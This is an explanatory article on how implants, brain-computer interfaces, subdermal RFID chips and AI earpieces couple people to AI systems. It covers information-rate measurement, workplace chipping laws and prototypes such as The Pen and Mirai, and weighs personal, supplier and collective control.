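# Implants, wearables and human control of AI

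## What it means to connect a person closely to an AI system

Wearable and implanted computing devices can link a person to an AI system more closely than a phone or a keyboard does. A job candidate who wants advice about salary can type a question to a chatbot on her phone before the interview and read the answer. If she instead wears an earpiece with an assistant that follows the interview, she might hear a suggestion to ask for ten per cent more while the employer is still talking. She did not request the suggestion, she has a second or two to act on it or let it pass, and nobody across the table knows that she received it. The same AI model could have produced the advice in both cases; only the link between the model and the candidate differs.

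*Coupling* is how closely a person is connected to an AI system. Some technologists think tight coupling is how people will keep control of advanced AI, while critics think it gives the AI, or the company that runs it, power over people. The dispute is hard to judge in general because the devices vary so much and the two sides often have different kinds of control in mind.

### The parts of a device

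A device that connects a person to an AI system has four parts. The sensor picks up signals from the wearer or the surroundings, such as speech, camera images, muscle activity at the wrist or electrical activity in the brain. The decoder, a trained model, turns those signals into an estimate of what the user intends. The AI system uses the estimate to produce a reply or an action. The output delivers the result to the person (a voice, a line of text on a lens, a pulse of current) or to the world (a moving cursor, a message, a robot arm).

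A prototype from October 2026 lets a man give tasks to an AI model through a brain implant. Engineers from Neuralink, the brain-implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, spent 72 hours at the home of a trial participant who had lost his speech. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, which draws on the company's blog, the man imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task. His implant records the attempt, and a decoder turns the recording into words. Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, then works as an AI agent, carrying out the task on his computer without needing his approval for each step. The implant is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity and turns it into commands or text. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain.

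The decoder and the AI system can each go wrong. If the decoder misreads the man's imagined words, the agent does something he never asked for. If the decoder is right but the agent makes a mistake, it does the task he set in a way he would have refused. The two errors may look the same to him, since either can result in a wrong email being sent. It can also be unclear where the decoder ends and the AI system begins. In a trial by the neurotechnology company Paradromics, software identifies the speech sounds that a woman is trying to make, assembles them into words and then, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*, builds whole sentences. At that last step the software is arguably composing some of what she says. Many medical implants, on the other hand, have no separate AI system. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026)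 traces the same sequence of sensing, decoding and output through several kinds of implant, and in the BCIs it describes, AI is used mainly in the decoder.

It also matters what starts the chain. *Consent in flux*, an article on BCIs and informed consent, distinguishes three kinds of interface: active ones, where the user performs a mental task such as imagining a movement; reactive ones, where the user pays attention to something external; and passive ones, which measure ongoing brain activity without any voluntary act. The distinction also applies to earpieces and glasses, some of which start when the wearer presses a button while others listen all the time. A person can refuse an active device by doing nothing, but the wearer of a passive one has to switch it off or take it off.

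### What makes coupling tight

Coupling tightens along four features: speed, constancy, the ability to write, and difficulty of removal.

Speed covers both the delay between an intention and its effect and the amount of information the link carries each second. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016, became the first person with a Neuralink implant in January 2024. *Research participants as ‘pioneers’?* quotes him telling an interviewer that the cursor was sometimes "moving before I think it to move". This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it points to a drawback of speed. Someone who types a command can delete it before sending it, and a faster link leaves less time to reconsider.

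Constancy is the share of the day that the link is running. A chip under the skin is linked only for the moment when a reader scans it, while Neuralink says one medical student sometimes uses his implant for 17 hours a day.

*Reading* is taking signals from the nervous system, and *writing* is sending signals into it. Today's speech implants only read. Conventional deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and other disorders, only writes, using a pulse generator to send steady current to a target deep in the brain whatever the patient's state. The newer adaptive kind does both, measuring a brain rhythm between 13 and 30 cycles a second that tracks the patient's motor symptoms and adjusting the current to match. This makes it a *closed loop*, a device that measures a person's state, acts on the person, measures the result and adjusts. Mavrych and colleagues also describe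 two-way BCIs that decode an intended movement and stimulate the brain's touch area in return, so that the user feels the object. Earpieces and glasses act through hearing and sight, so they do not write in this sense. A wearer can notice a spoken suggestion, doubt it and ignore it, but current in the brain may affect a person without giving them that chance.

A device can be hard to remove because removal may require surgery and because the person may have come to rely on what the device does. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review of the published evidence, Tu (2026) lists reported harms that include wound complications, changes in the hardware and the loss of functions on which participants may depend. Tu also finds that data on removing implants are limited.

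The table gives a rough placing of typical devices. Individual products vary.

| Device | Speed | Constancy | Writing | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip under the skin | Instant, but sends only stored data | Moments, when a reader is near | No | A small cut |
| Ear-worn device | The pace of speech | Minutes to all day | No; acts through hearing | Seconds |
| Smart glasses | Speech or touch in, sight and sound out | Hours | No; acts through sight and hearing | Seconds |
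| Wristband | Quick for small gestures | Often day and night | Usually no; acts through vibration | Seconds |
| Brain implant | For some users, close to a computer mouse | Much of the day; some stimulators run without a break | Some do | Surgery |

Whether a device is inside the body is a poor guide to how closely it links a person to a system. A payment chip under the skin is harder to remove than an earpiece that listens and talks all day, but its link to the person is looser in every other respect.

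### Measuring the speed of a link

Engineers compare links by their *information rate*, the amount that a link conveys each second, in bits, after allowing for errors. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. For a device with which the user picks one of N options and the decoder gets the choice right with probability P, the standard formula for the bits in each choice is:

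B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

*Beyond Flickering* (2026), a study of interfaces that work through moving images, credits the formula to Wolpaw and colleagues in 2002. The term log₂ N is the information that an error-free choice would convey. The other two terms, which are never positive, subtract the information lost to errors, because whoever receives the choice cannot be sure that it is right or, if it is wrong, which of the remaining N − 1 options the user meant. *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs* (2023) derives the formula from mutual information, which here is the uncertainty about the decoder's output minus the uncertainty that remains once the intended option is known.

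For example, a keyboard with 26 letters and ten digits has N = 36. At 95 per cent accuracy, the first term, log₂ 36, is 5.17, the second is 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 = −0.07, and the third is 0.05 × log₂(0.05/35) = −0.47. Their sum, B, is about 4.6 bits per choice, about a tenth less than with perfect accuracy. At 12 choices a minute, that is about 56 bits a minute, or 0.9 bits a second. B falls to 3.4 bits at 80 per cent accuracy and to zero at chance, when one choice in 36 is correct.

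How the engineers count time matters as much as accuracy. At 12 choices a minute, each choice takes five seconds. *Beyond Flickering* includes in that time the pause of 2 to 2.5 seconds between trials; leaving out a 2.5-second pause would make the same keyboard look twice as fast. *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) gives a real case of similar size, in which a user choosing among ten options every four seconds with perfect accuracy would convey at most 0.83 bits a second. Neuralink claims far higher rates, based on its own measurements of its device. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), which relays the company's publications, says that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second and that several participants have reached that range.

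The formula assumes that all N options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones. In real text, E is much more common than Z, so the text carries less information than the formula gives. A larger limitation for human control is that B measures how reliably a choice gets through, but doesn't measure who drew up the options or what happens afterwards. A user who answers yes or no to an AI agent's plan sends at most one bit, and the agent may take a hundred steps based on that answer. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that faster links will keep humans in control.

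### Three kinds of control

*Personal control* is the wearer's ability to decide what the device does and what they do, including the ability to refuse and to switch the device off. *Supplier power* is the power a company, employer or state gains over the wearer through the device. *Collective control* is the ability of people and institutions to direct, correct and stop advanced AI systems.

A device can reduce its wearer's personal control while giving someone else more power over the wearer. The company BrainCo designed a headband that records brain activity through the scalp and gives teachers data on how attentive their pupils are. Some Chinese schools have tried it. A pupil who could once daydream unobserved loses a little personal control, and the school gains power over the pupil. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*,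 add that researchers have questioned whether such headsets measure attention reliably. Even if the readings are wrong, the school can still use them to reward or punish pupils. A pupil can take the headband off in a second, but may need permission to do so.

An implant can also increase both a person's control and the supplier's power over that person, as it did for Arbaugh. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for LIFE magazine, describes how Arbaugh used to work a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant let him move a cursor by intending to. Some weeks after the operation, several of its threads came out of his brain and he lost control of the cursor. Neuralink restored it by changing the algorithm that reads the signals, as Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) recounts. Arbaugh could not have made that repair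 himself. He can do much more than before, but only for as long as the company maintains the software. The company benefits too, because it now trains its decoders on the more than 50,000 hours of neural recordings that participants have streamed, over 9,000 from the first participant alone, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*.

This sort of dependence is fairly visible, but users may not notice when an AI system steers them. Erler and Müller point out that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. They propose certification and a requirement that the device justify each recommendation in detail, though they concede that such justifications may be hard to engineer. They would be harder still to provide through an earpiece, because the wearer has no screen and only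 two seconds to listen.

Personal control does not guarantee collective control. A million people may each be able to take out an earpiece without any of them being able to correct the model that generates its speech. Collective control can also exist without personal control. A regulator that could order a supplier to withdraw a faulty model would have some collective control even if no wearer could refuse an update.

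### What people can buy or try in late 2026

Ear-worn devices, smart glasses and wristbands with AI functions are ordinary consumer goods, and specialist sellers offer chips to implant under the skin. The established brain implants are those that write to the brain by stimulating it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved deep brain stimulation in 1997, and *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 244,000 patients worldwide have benefited from it. Even so, only 1 to 2 per cent of eligible Americans with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor receive it each year, and Jha and colleagues expect brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) to spread slowly too.

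BCIs that read movement or speech are mostly experimental, but on 13 March 2026 Reuters reported that China's drug regulator had approved one for sale. It helps people with spinal injuries in the neck grasp objects by means of a glove. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) confirms the approval of the device, called NEO, and reports 32 cases in the trial, which the university's Huashan Hospital helped to lead. Reuters wrote that the electrodes go directly into the brain, but the same report called the implantation "extradural", and Isaacs-Thomas (2026), in *ICYMI*, places them on the dura mater, the outer layer of tissue around the brain. China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) noted that at the time of approval the maker, Neuracle, expected the first clinical use later in the year. The label "world first" needs qualifying,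 since in 2025 the FDA cleared a thin array from Precision Neuroscience that lies on the brain's surface, though only for implantation of up to 30 days.

Neuralink has no approved product, and Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that its implant remains investigational. On 25 November 2026 the company announced FDA permission for a pivotal trial, the large study that comes before an application to sell, in people with the motor neuron disease ALS. The announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), gives "30+ participants" to date. Reuters reported the company's earlier totals of 12 people in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. Jha and colleagues, one of whom has implanted the device in two patients, also list 12 for 2024 and 2025, so the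 oldest figure has scholarly support, while the newer ones come only from the company.

*Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders* lists other trials under way, including those of Blackrock Neurotech and Onward Medical. Synchron, whose implant reaches the brain through a vein, paused trials of its second-generation device in November 2026 because of a performance problem in the lead that carries the signals. The company says it found no safety problem. Tu's review warns against treating any type of implanted BCI as generally safe, because the patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

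## Identification and payment chips under the skin

People with a microchip under the skin mostly use it like a swipe card. The chip sits in a glass capsule about the size of a grain of rice, usually between the thumb and index finger. More than 50,000 people worldwide had one by 2024, according to the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, cited in HeraldNet's *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new WA law* (2026). Few people have adopted the technology since it was first tried in 1998, but at least a dozen US states have passed laws to stop employers from forcing staff to get a chip.

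### How a passive chip works

The chip has no battery. A reader, such as the panel beside an office door, gives off an electromagnetic field. When the wearer's hand comes within a few centimetres, the field produces a voltage in a small coil inside the capsule, which powers the chip only while it stays in the field. The chip then sends its stored data, usually just an identification number, to the reader by radio. A computer looks up the number in a database and opens the door if the number is on the list. Other information about the wearer, such as a name or an account balance, is normally kept in the database.

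Engineers call this passive radio-frequency identification (RFID), where "passive" means that the chip has no power of its own. Near-field communication, the version in contactless bank cards, works the same way. Heffernan, Vetere and Chang (2022) explain in *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* that the range depends on the size of the antenna. An antenna small enough to fit through a needle therefore has a short range. Tags with batteries work over several metres but are too large to insert. Injectable chips hold a few bytes at most, far too little for an AI model. They cannot sense thought, and the only thing any of them sense is body temperature, which some give when a reader scans them.

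Paying with an implant is harder than opening doors with one, because injectable chips do not meet the technical standard for bank cards. Most chip payments have therefore gone through closed accounts, where an office or club deducts the price from the wearer's balance, as with a gift card. The retailer Dangerous Things will convert a small bank card into an implant, but it is 37 mm long, has to be inserted through a scalpel cut and expires when the card does. Heffernan and colleagues also describe Walletmor's purpose-built payment chip, which worked only in the EU and also expires.

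### From a laboratory door to the office vending machine

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, became the first known person with such a chip in August 1998. *Cyborg scientist opens a door to the future* (Radford, 1998) reported that his capsule was 23 mm long and 3 mm wide. Antennas around his department picked up its signal, and a computer greeted him at the entrance, opened his laboratory door and switched on the lights. He kept the implant for nine days. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* pointed out that a smart card in his jacket pocket would have done the same.

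Warwick had the chip implanted in his arm for reasons related to AI. He told Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) that computers might match or exceed human brains within 20 to 30 years, and that implants could help people avoid a takeover by machines. His chip did not help with this because it only signalled where he was. He said that after a few days he felt "quite a closeness to the computer", and he spoke of linking up his brain, but the capsule had no connection to his nerves. If the feeling was real, it came from living in a building that reacted to him.

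According to the Federal Register (2004), the FDA cleared VeriChip on 12 October 2004 and placed it in class II, the category for devices that must meet special controls. The chip was implanted in the upper arm and let hospital staff identify a patient and look up the patient's records. The FDA's guidance, *Implantable Radiofrequency Transponder System for Patient Identification and Health Information* (2004), lists the risks those controls address, including tissue reactions, movement of the chip within the body and breaches of information security.

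John Halamka, a doctor and hospital technology chief, had a VeriChip implanted in December 2004 and described it in a published debate, *What Are the Benefits and Risks of Fitting Patients with Radiofrequency Identification* (Levine, Adida and colleagues, 2007). The procedure took five minutes. His chip held an unencrypted 16-digit number that pointed to a password-protected website with his health records. He thought it could help patients who cannot speak for themselves, such as those who have fainted or have Alzheimer's disease. Few hospitals adopted the VeriChip. A Barcelona beach club used implanted chips to admit VIP guests and charge them for drinks, and staff of Mexico's attorney general used them to enter secure areas, but VeriChip never came into wide use and the company no longer exists. Heffernan and colleagues found no sign that the chips on sale in 2022 had federal safety certification.

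Chips came to offices later. Epicenter, a shared workplace in Stockholm for some 2,000 people, began offering them in January 2015. *Cyborgs at work* (Brooks, 2017) reported that by April 2017 about 150 people had chips and were opening doors, operating printers and buying smoothies with a wave of the hand. According to BioEdge, only about 75 of the 150 worked in the building, and the rest had come to its open events. On that count, fewer than 4 per cent of the workers had accepted a chip.

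Three Square Market, a Wisconsin company that supplies self-service shops for break rooms, also offered chip implants to its headquarters staff in August 2017. About 50 accepted, more than half of the staff there, which reports put at 80 or 92. They used the chips to enter the building, log on to computers and buy snacks. A year later, MIT Technology Review found that about 80 of the company's 250 employees had chips, and that one software engineer, Sam Bengtson, used his 10 to 15 times a day. As far as the company's president knew, only two people had had their chips removed, both when they left the company.

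The chief executive, Todd Westby, predicted in 2017 that such chips would become standard for passports, public transport and "all purchasing opportunities", as TurnTo23 reported. Apart from some Swedish train tickets, little of this has happened. Biohax, the Swedish company that implanted the chips at both workplaces, accounted for about 4,000 chips in 2018, according to *Your boss can’t force you to get microchipped* (Factor, 2026).

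### Does the chip tie a person to AI?

Very little information passes over the link. Each scan at Three Square Market in 2018 identified one employee among 250, which conveys log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. Fifteen scans a day come to about 120 bits. The keyboard in the earlier worked example, at about 56 bits a minute after allowing for errors, would convey as much in about two minutes. Even this comparison overstates what the chip conveys, because it sends the same number every time. The wearer chooses only which reader to touch, which a plastic card conveys equally well, and receives nothing back through the chip.

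The chip gives an AI system a reliable identity to attach to other data. Each scan can leave a record of who was at which door, or who bought which drink, and when. Radford's article already described a hypothetical building that would learn Warwick's preferences for light and temperature. An employer today could run a model over a year of such records to look for unusual absences or long breaks. But the model would run on the employer's computers and would work just as well on records from plastic badges. The reports from Epicenter and Three Square Market describe locks, printers and vending machines, but no AI analysis of the staff.

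Researchers disagree about whether implanted chips can be used for tracking. Heffernan and colleagues write that they cannot, because the chips transmit nothing outside a reader's field. They suggest that science fiction has led people to think otherwise, but concede that this explanation still needs testing. They are right about a wearer walking down an ordinary street, but Warwick's building had enough antennas for anyone at a screen in his department to follow him from one office to another. In the 2007 debate, Adida, Mandl and Kohane feared that shops and police forces would install readers in the same way, and they repeated a description of the chip as "a kind of license plate for people".

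They also thought a hidden reader could work from up to a few feet away. If the true range is a few centimetres, a hidden reader has to be somewhere people put their hands, such as a shop counter, and secretly tracking a whole city looks impractical. An employer doesn't need to hide a reader, since staff must present their chips at the door anyway.

A phone is a much better tracking device than an implanted chip. It can report its location all day and, unlike the chip, gives its owner access to an AI assistant. All About Circuits reported that Three Square Market's president, Patrick McMullan, advised people worried about security to "take your cell phone and throw it away". Even an ordinary staff badge has a longer range than an implant, because its antenna is bigger. For doors and payments, the main benefit to the wearer is that a chip in the hand is hard to lose or leave at home.

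The same property is the main objection to it. Brooks notes that swipe cards and phones can generate the same records of attendance and purchases, but that a person cannot easily get away from the chip. A worker who wants to go somewhere unrecorded can leave a badge in a drawer, but one with a chip has to avoid the readers or have the chip removed. Xconomy's *Wisconsin Company Offers to Put RFID Chips in Employees’ Bodies* quotes a Three Square Market executive saying that it comes out "like a splinter", so removal may be physically easy. Asking for removal while still working for the company that offered the chip could be more awkward, and the two known removals at Three Square Market did not test this.

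Implanted chips are also harder to secure. After critics showed how strangers might read the chips in new US passports, the government encrypted the data, printed the key inside the passport and shielded the chip while the passport is closed. Adida, Mandl and Kohane observe that the printed key and the shield are hard to replicate in a body. If an implant with a fixed number is cloned, the person needs a new implant rather than just a new access card. Halamka acknowledged in 2007 that a thief could read a chip on the subway and replay its signal to open a secure door. He called the risk theoretical because hardly anyone used implants as keys, but Epicenter and Three Square Market later used them that way. Chips also go out of date, and Bengtson expected that he and his colleagues might need some kind of "upgrade program".

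### Laws against compulsory chips

According to Fortune (2026), Wisconsin passed the first US state law against compulsory chipping in 2006, eleven years before Three Square Market's offer. The company's scheme was voluntary, so the law did not prohibit it.

The newest law is Washington state's House Bill 2303, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on 11 March 2026 and which took effect on 11 June. Under the law, an employer may not "request, require, or coerce" an employee or job applicant to have a microchip implanted, for any reason (ADP, *Washington Prohibits Mandatory Employee Microchipping*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) says the law applies to private-sector employers. The law defines a microchip as a device under the skin that contains a unique identification number or personal information that an external scanner can retrieve. Medical devices and wearables are exempt. Workers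 whose employers break the law can sue for an injunction, actual and punitive damages, and legal fees (LexisNexis, *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping*, 2026).

Washington's ban on asking workers to get a chip goes further than a ban on requiring one. *Washington State Tells Employers Not to Get Under Their Employees’ Skin* (Gibson, 2026) notes that workers there may still get a chip on their own initiative. But an employer that invited its staff to a chipping party might well be breaking the law. Indiana's 2020 law forbids employers to make an implant a condition of a job, a particular position, or extra pay or benefits, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Device implantation as a condition of employment* (2020). HeraldNet reports that Alabama makes violations a felony and that Nevada prohibits even voluntary chipping of workers. Nevada's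 rule protects workers from hidden pressure, but it also takes some personal control away from those who want a chip.

Sources disagree on how many states have such laws. Factor and Fortune count Washington as the fourteenth, and LexisNexis counts at least 11 besides Washington. Heffernan and colleagues had already counted 17 in 2022, possibly because they included laws on forced chipping outside work. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4881* (2026), a bill posted in March, uses the same "request, require, or coerce" wording.

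Critics call these laws premature, and the facts largely support that criticism. No US company was known to require chips when Washington acted, and nobody had reported even voluntary workplace chipping in the state. The bill's sponsor, Representative Brianna Thomas, also made a weak argument for it. She told The Washington Times (2026) that microchips would let employers track workers "during work hours and at home", but the chips now in use could not do that unless the worker had a reader at home.

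Her better argument was that a legislature should protect workers before the technology becomes widespread. Refusing is easy while almost nobody has a chip. At Three Square Market, more than half of the headquarters staff had one within weeks of the offer, and in a workplace like that an employee who declines may worry about how it looks, even if the employer says nothing. Acting early was also easy. No employer had to dismantle anything, nobody testified against the bill, and it passed the House by 87 votes to 6 and the Senate unanimously.

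The law restricts surveillance much less than its supporters' language implies. Ferguson said at the signing that chips could become a way "to control or monitor employee behavior", but as Gibson points out, the law leaves employers free to monitor workers in other ways. The law still allows an employer in Washington to require a badge that records the same doors and times as a chip would, and to analyze the records with any AI it likes. Workers can, however, take the badge off at the end of the day.

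## AI assistants worn in the ear

A wearer can take out an ear-worn assistant in a second, unlike a chip under the skin, but the assistant can also do more than the chip. It can carry speech in both directions all day and connect the wearer to a large AI model. How much control the wearer keeps depends largely on what starts and stops the assistant.

### How the devices work

A typical device has microphones, a small speaker, motion sensors and some kind of button, and a few also have a camera. The microphones pick up the wearer's voice and nearby sounds, and the motion sensors detect head movements. Wearers of the AirPods 5, earbuds that Apple (2026) announced in September, can answer the voice assistant Siri by nodding for yes or shaking their head for no.

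The earpiece usually shares the computing with a nearby phone and remote servers. Its battery is tiny, so it handles light tasks that need an immediate response, such as cancelling noise. The phone runs small AI models, and the servers run large ones. A spoken question goes from the earpiece to the phone, then to a server if the phone can't answer it. The reply is spoken through the earpiece, so only the wearer hears it.

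This arrangement gives the supplier some power over the wearer. The new Siri, called Siri AI, needs a recent iPhone and relies partly on Apple's servers. Apple limits daily use of those servers and plans to charge for more. A wearer who depends on the assistant could reach the limit mid-afternoon.

An earpiece can reply privately, but people nearby can hear a question the user speaks aloud. Nodding can replace speech only when the user's answer is yes or no. AlterEgo, a wearable that the MIT Media Lab began developing in 2018, is meant to let users ask questions silently. It picks up nerve signals that arise when a user deliberately forms words without saying them, so the user can question a computer and receive an answer with no visible action. The project became a company in early 2025. If the technology works well in ordinary life, people nearby will have no way to notice the question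 or the answer.

### Software that selects what the wearer hears

Some hearing aids use AI without offering any advice. A simple hearing aid amplifies the next table in a restaurant along with the person opposite. Newer ones contain a neural network that engineers have trained on mixtures of clean speech and noise. The hearing aid cuts the incoming sound into short moments and narrow bands of pitch, and the network estimates how much of each piece is speech. One textbook rule then multiplies the piece by

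G = S / (S + N)

where S is the power of the speech and N is the power of the noise. If the speech has nine times the power of the noise, G is 0.9 and the piece passes almost unchanged. If the noise has nine times the power of the speech, G is 0.1, which makes the piece 20 decibels quieter. The hearing aid puts the pieces back together and plays them within thousandths of a second.

An earpiece that separates speech from background noise gives more personal control to someone who had stopped going to restaurants because they couldn't follow the conversation. But it also picks up speech from the next table, so designers need further rules about which speech matters, such as favouring sounds from the front. The device might then filter out a question from a waiter standing behind the wearer. Wearers can reject bad advice because they hear it, but they can't overrule this filtering if they don't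 know the waiter spoke.

AirPods make similar adjustments for people with ordinary hearing. Adaptive Audio changes the mix of outside sound and noise cancellation to suit the surroundings, and Conversation Awareness turns the music down when the wearer starts to speak. Live Translation goes further, because the wearer hears the software's version of what the other person said. The wearer has to start it by pressing both earbuds, giving a spoken command or using a button on the phone. A wearer who doesn't know the other language has little chance of catching a translation mistake.

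### What is on sale and what is only reported

Apple announced AirPods 5 on 9 September 2026, priced at $129 and on sale from 18 September. On 14 September it began releasing a test version of Siri AI, initially in English and not on iPhones in the EU. Siri AI can draw on the wearer's messages, emails and photos, for example to find a restaurant's address in a booking confirmation and start navigation. Hands-free access works on all AirPods, so a software update gave people with older AirPods and a suitable iPhone a much more capable assistant.

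AirPods with cameras are known only from reports. Tom's Guide's *Gurman*, relaying a mid-2026 story by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, gives late 2027 as the expected date. The cameras would let Siri see what the wearer is looking at but would not take photos or video for the wearer. Lights on the earbuds would show other people when data was going to the cloud. This would be useful, but the cameras could be on without the lights showing it, since a phone could process some images without sending them to the cloud.

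OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said little on the record about its plans. *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in an interview that it is working on a "family of devices" that are "coming soon", but he gave no date. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. They say the first consumer device from the team of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, will not be worn in the ear. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) describes a portable speaker that has a camera, a battery and parts that move by themselves, and that would also read its owner's emails.

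Horne (2026) writes in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* that OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027. The plans could still change. Apple sued OpenAI in July, alleging that it misused trade secrets to speed up its hardware work, and Sen notes in *Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device* that the case may affect the design. OpenAI rejects the allegation.

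OpenAI is also reportedly developing a phone, though it has not shown one. According to Centrum.cz's *OpenAI chystá vlastní telefon a sestaví ho továrna, která vyrábí iPhony*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects mass production to begin in 2028. The phone's chip would have two AI units, one for demanding jobs and a low-power one to keep an AI agent running constantly in the background.

### Why an AI company would build hardware

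ChatGPT already runs on phones and laptops, but Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and the iPhone at Apple, thinks OpenAI needs its own device to collect data. He told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that an AI system gives better and quicker answers when it knows more about the user's situation. A phone has the sensors to supply that context, but Apple's privacy rules keep OpenAI from getting it, so OpenAI has to build microphones, cameras and a location sensor into its own product. Fadell imagines "a stripped-out smartphone without a screen" that sends what it senses through the user's phone to AI agents, which might run in the cloud.

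In January he had said more bluntly that the user would connect such a device like a pair of headphones, and that OpenAI could avoid the permissions Apple requires of an app. AppleInsider quotes him describing it as "sucking up all of your context and getting rid of privacy concerns".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives a different explanation. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he said current computers "were designed for a world without AI". He expanded on this in an interview published on 21 October 2026 and reported in Antena 3's *OpenAI construiește o nouă „casă” pentru AI*. When an AI agent uses a laptop, he said, the machine spends energy drawing a screen for a human, and the agent then has to read the screen instead of getting the data directly. He added that much of life happens away from a computer. He said he could put his phone on the table to record the interview,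 but it would be awkward and nobody would be sure when it was recording. If someone else walked in, the AI wouldn't know to keep quiet about a secret the two of them had just shared. When Fadell's claim appeared in November, OpenAI responded by pointing to a video of Altman making the argument about screens, according to Amar Ujala's *एपल की प्राइवेसी से परेशान ऑल्टमैन*.

Fadell and Altman both think the AI needs to know much more about the user's surroundings, and Altman has said he wants a device with "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life" (Fortune, 2025). But Fadell thinks Apple's rules stand in the way, while Altman thinks the shape of the phone does. Their explanations therefore differ on whether OpenAI would still build the device if Apple dropped its restrictions. On Altman's account it would, because a phone in a pocket still can't see who has come into the room.

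Altman's example also shows that Fadell's November wording was too strong. If a phone on the table can record a conversation, Apple does not block all such data, and Fadell's earlier point about permissions is more convincing. Fadell is also guessing from outside OpenAI. In January he expected glasses or a pen, but Bloomberg's sources have since described a speaker.

Who sets the rules matters more to the wearer than the motive does. On an iPhone, Apple controls OpenAI's access to the microphone, and its permission requests let the user refuse. On its own device, OpenAI would decide whether and how to ask for permission. Apple already has that control with Siri and AirPods, since it makes the assistant, the earbuds and the phone. Cristiano Amon, head of the chipmaker Qualcomm, told Fortune (2026) that control of the industry is moving from the operating system and the app store to the agents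 people choose. He is describing the same shift in supplier power, though he has an interest in saying so because Qualcomm sells chips for new kinds of device.

### The Pen: an assistant for one task at a time

Designers also have to decide whether an assistant should run all the time. Reuters (2025) described an OpenAI plan to release simpler devices for particular tasks first and always-on ones later, partly because a powerful enough computer inside the device might take years to mature. Two research prototypes take opposite approaches.

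In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) describe a device they built that looks like a pen and sits behind the ear. The user puts it on at the start of a task and takes it off at the end. It has a microphone, a camera, a speaker, a pressure sensor and a small motor that vibrates to show what the device is doing. The user presses once to take a photo, or presses and holds to ask a question, such as what a passage in a textbook means, and the device answers aloud. It processes data locally.

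Six first-time users aged 18 to 53 tried the device while studying or working at a whiteboard, in sessions of 12 to 30 minutes. They then filled in a survey and described the experience in their own words. Taking the device off felt like a definite end and relieved any sense that the system was still involved, but putting it on did not feel like a clear beginning. One participant said a session seemed to start only with a press.

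The finding about the start is more informative than the one about the end. Tussa and Heredia had told everyone to treat putting the device on as the start and taking it off as the end, so when participants agreed about the end, they may partly have been repeating the instructions. Their uncertainty about the start went against the instructions, so it more likely came from using the device. The uncertainty was also reasonable, because The Pen takes photos and accepts questions only when the user presses it.

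Participants felt that using the device in short sessions gave them more control, and several preferred to use it only at chosen moments. Using it also took effort, since some photos needed repeated attempts and sensor failures interrupted the work it was supposed to help with. Participants were uncomfortable using it around other people, mainly because others might hear and because of how people view wearable cameras. They liked being in control but also wanted the device to offer more help without being asked.

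A study of six people can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is. If one user in five would find some feature of The Pen intolerable, the chance that a random group of six would include no such user is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Even if all six had agreed on something, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all users who agree would run from 54 to 100 per cent. These calculations assume a random sample, but Tussa and Heredia recruited locally, and they rarely say how many of the six held a given view. They did not compare The Pen with an always-on device, so the study can't show that short sessions give people more control than constant use would. Half an hour is also too short to find out whether people would keep taking the device off once they were used to it.

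### Mirai: an inner voice that is always on

Mirai, by contrast, is meant to speak before the user asks. Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2025) designed it at MIT and the National University of Singapore to help people do what they already intend to do, such as eat better or spend less time on their phones. They argue in *Mirai* that ordinary habit apps often fail at this because the user has to open them, which someone reaching for a snack out of habit doesn't stop to do.

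During set-up, the user describes their goals and the person they would like to be, and commercial software copies their voice. A camera then takes five pictures a second, which Mirai processes in two-second batches, discarding blurred pictures and near-duplicates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describes the scene from the remaining pictures, and a second model judges whether the scene is relevant to the user's goals. A timing filter allows a response when the situation changes, or at set intervals while it stays the same, so that Mirai doesn't interrupt constantly. The speaking part of the system receives this information, along with anything the user says aloud, and can reply at once, wait or stay silent. When it speaks, it uses the copied voice and talks in the first person.

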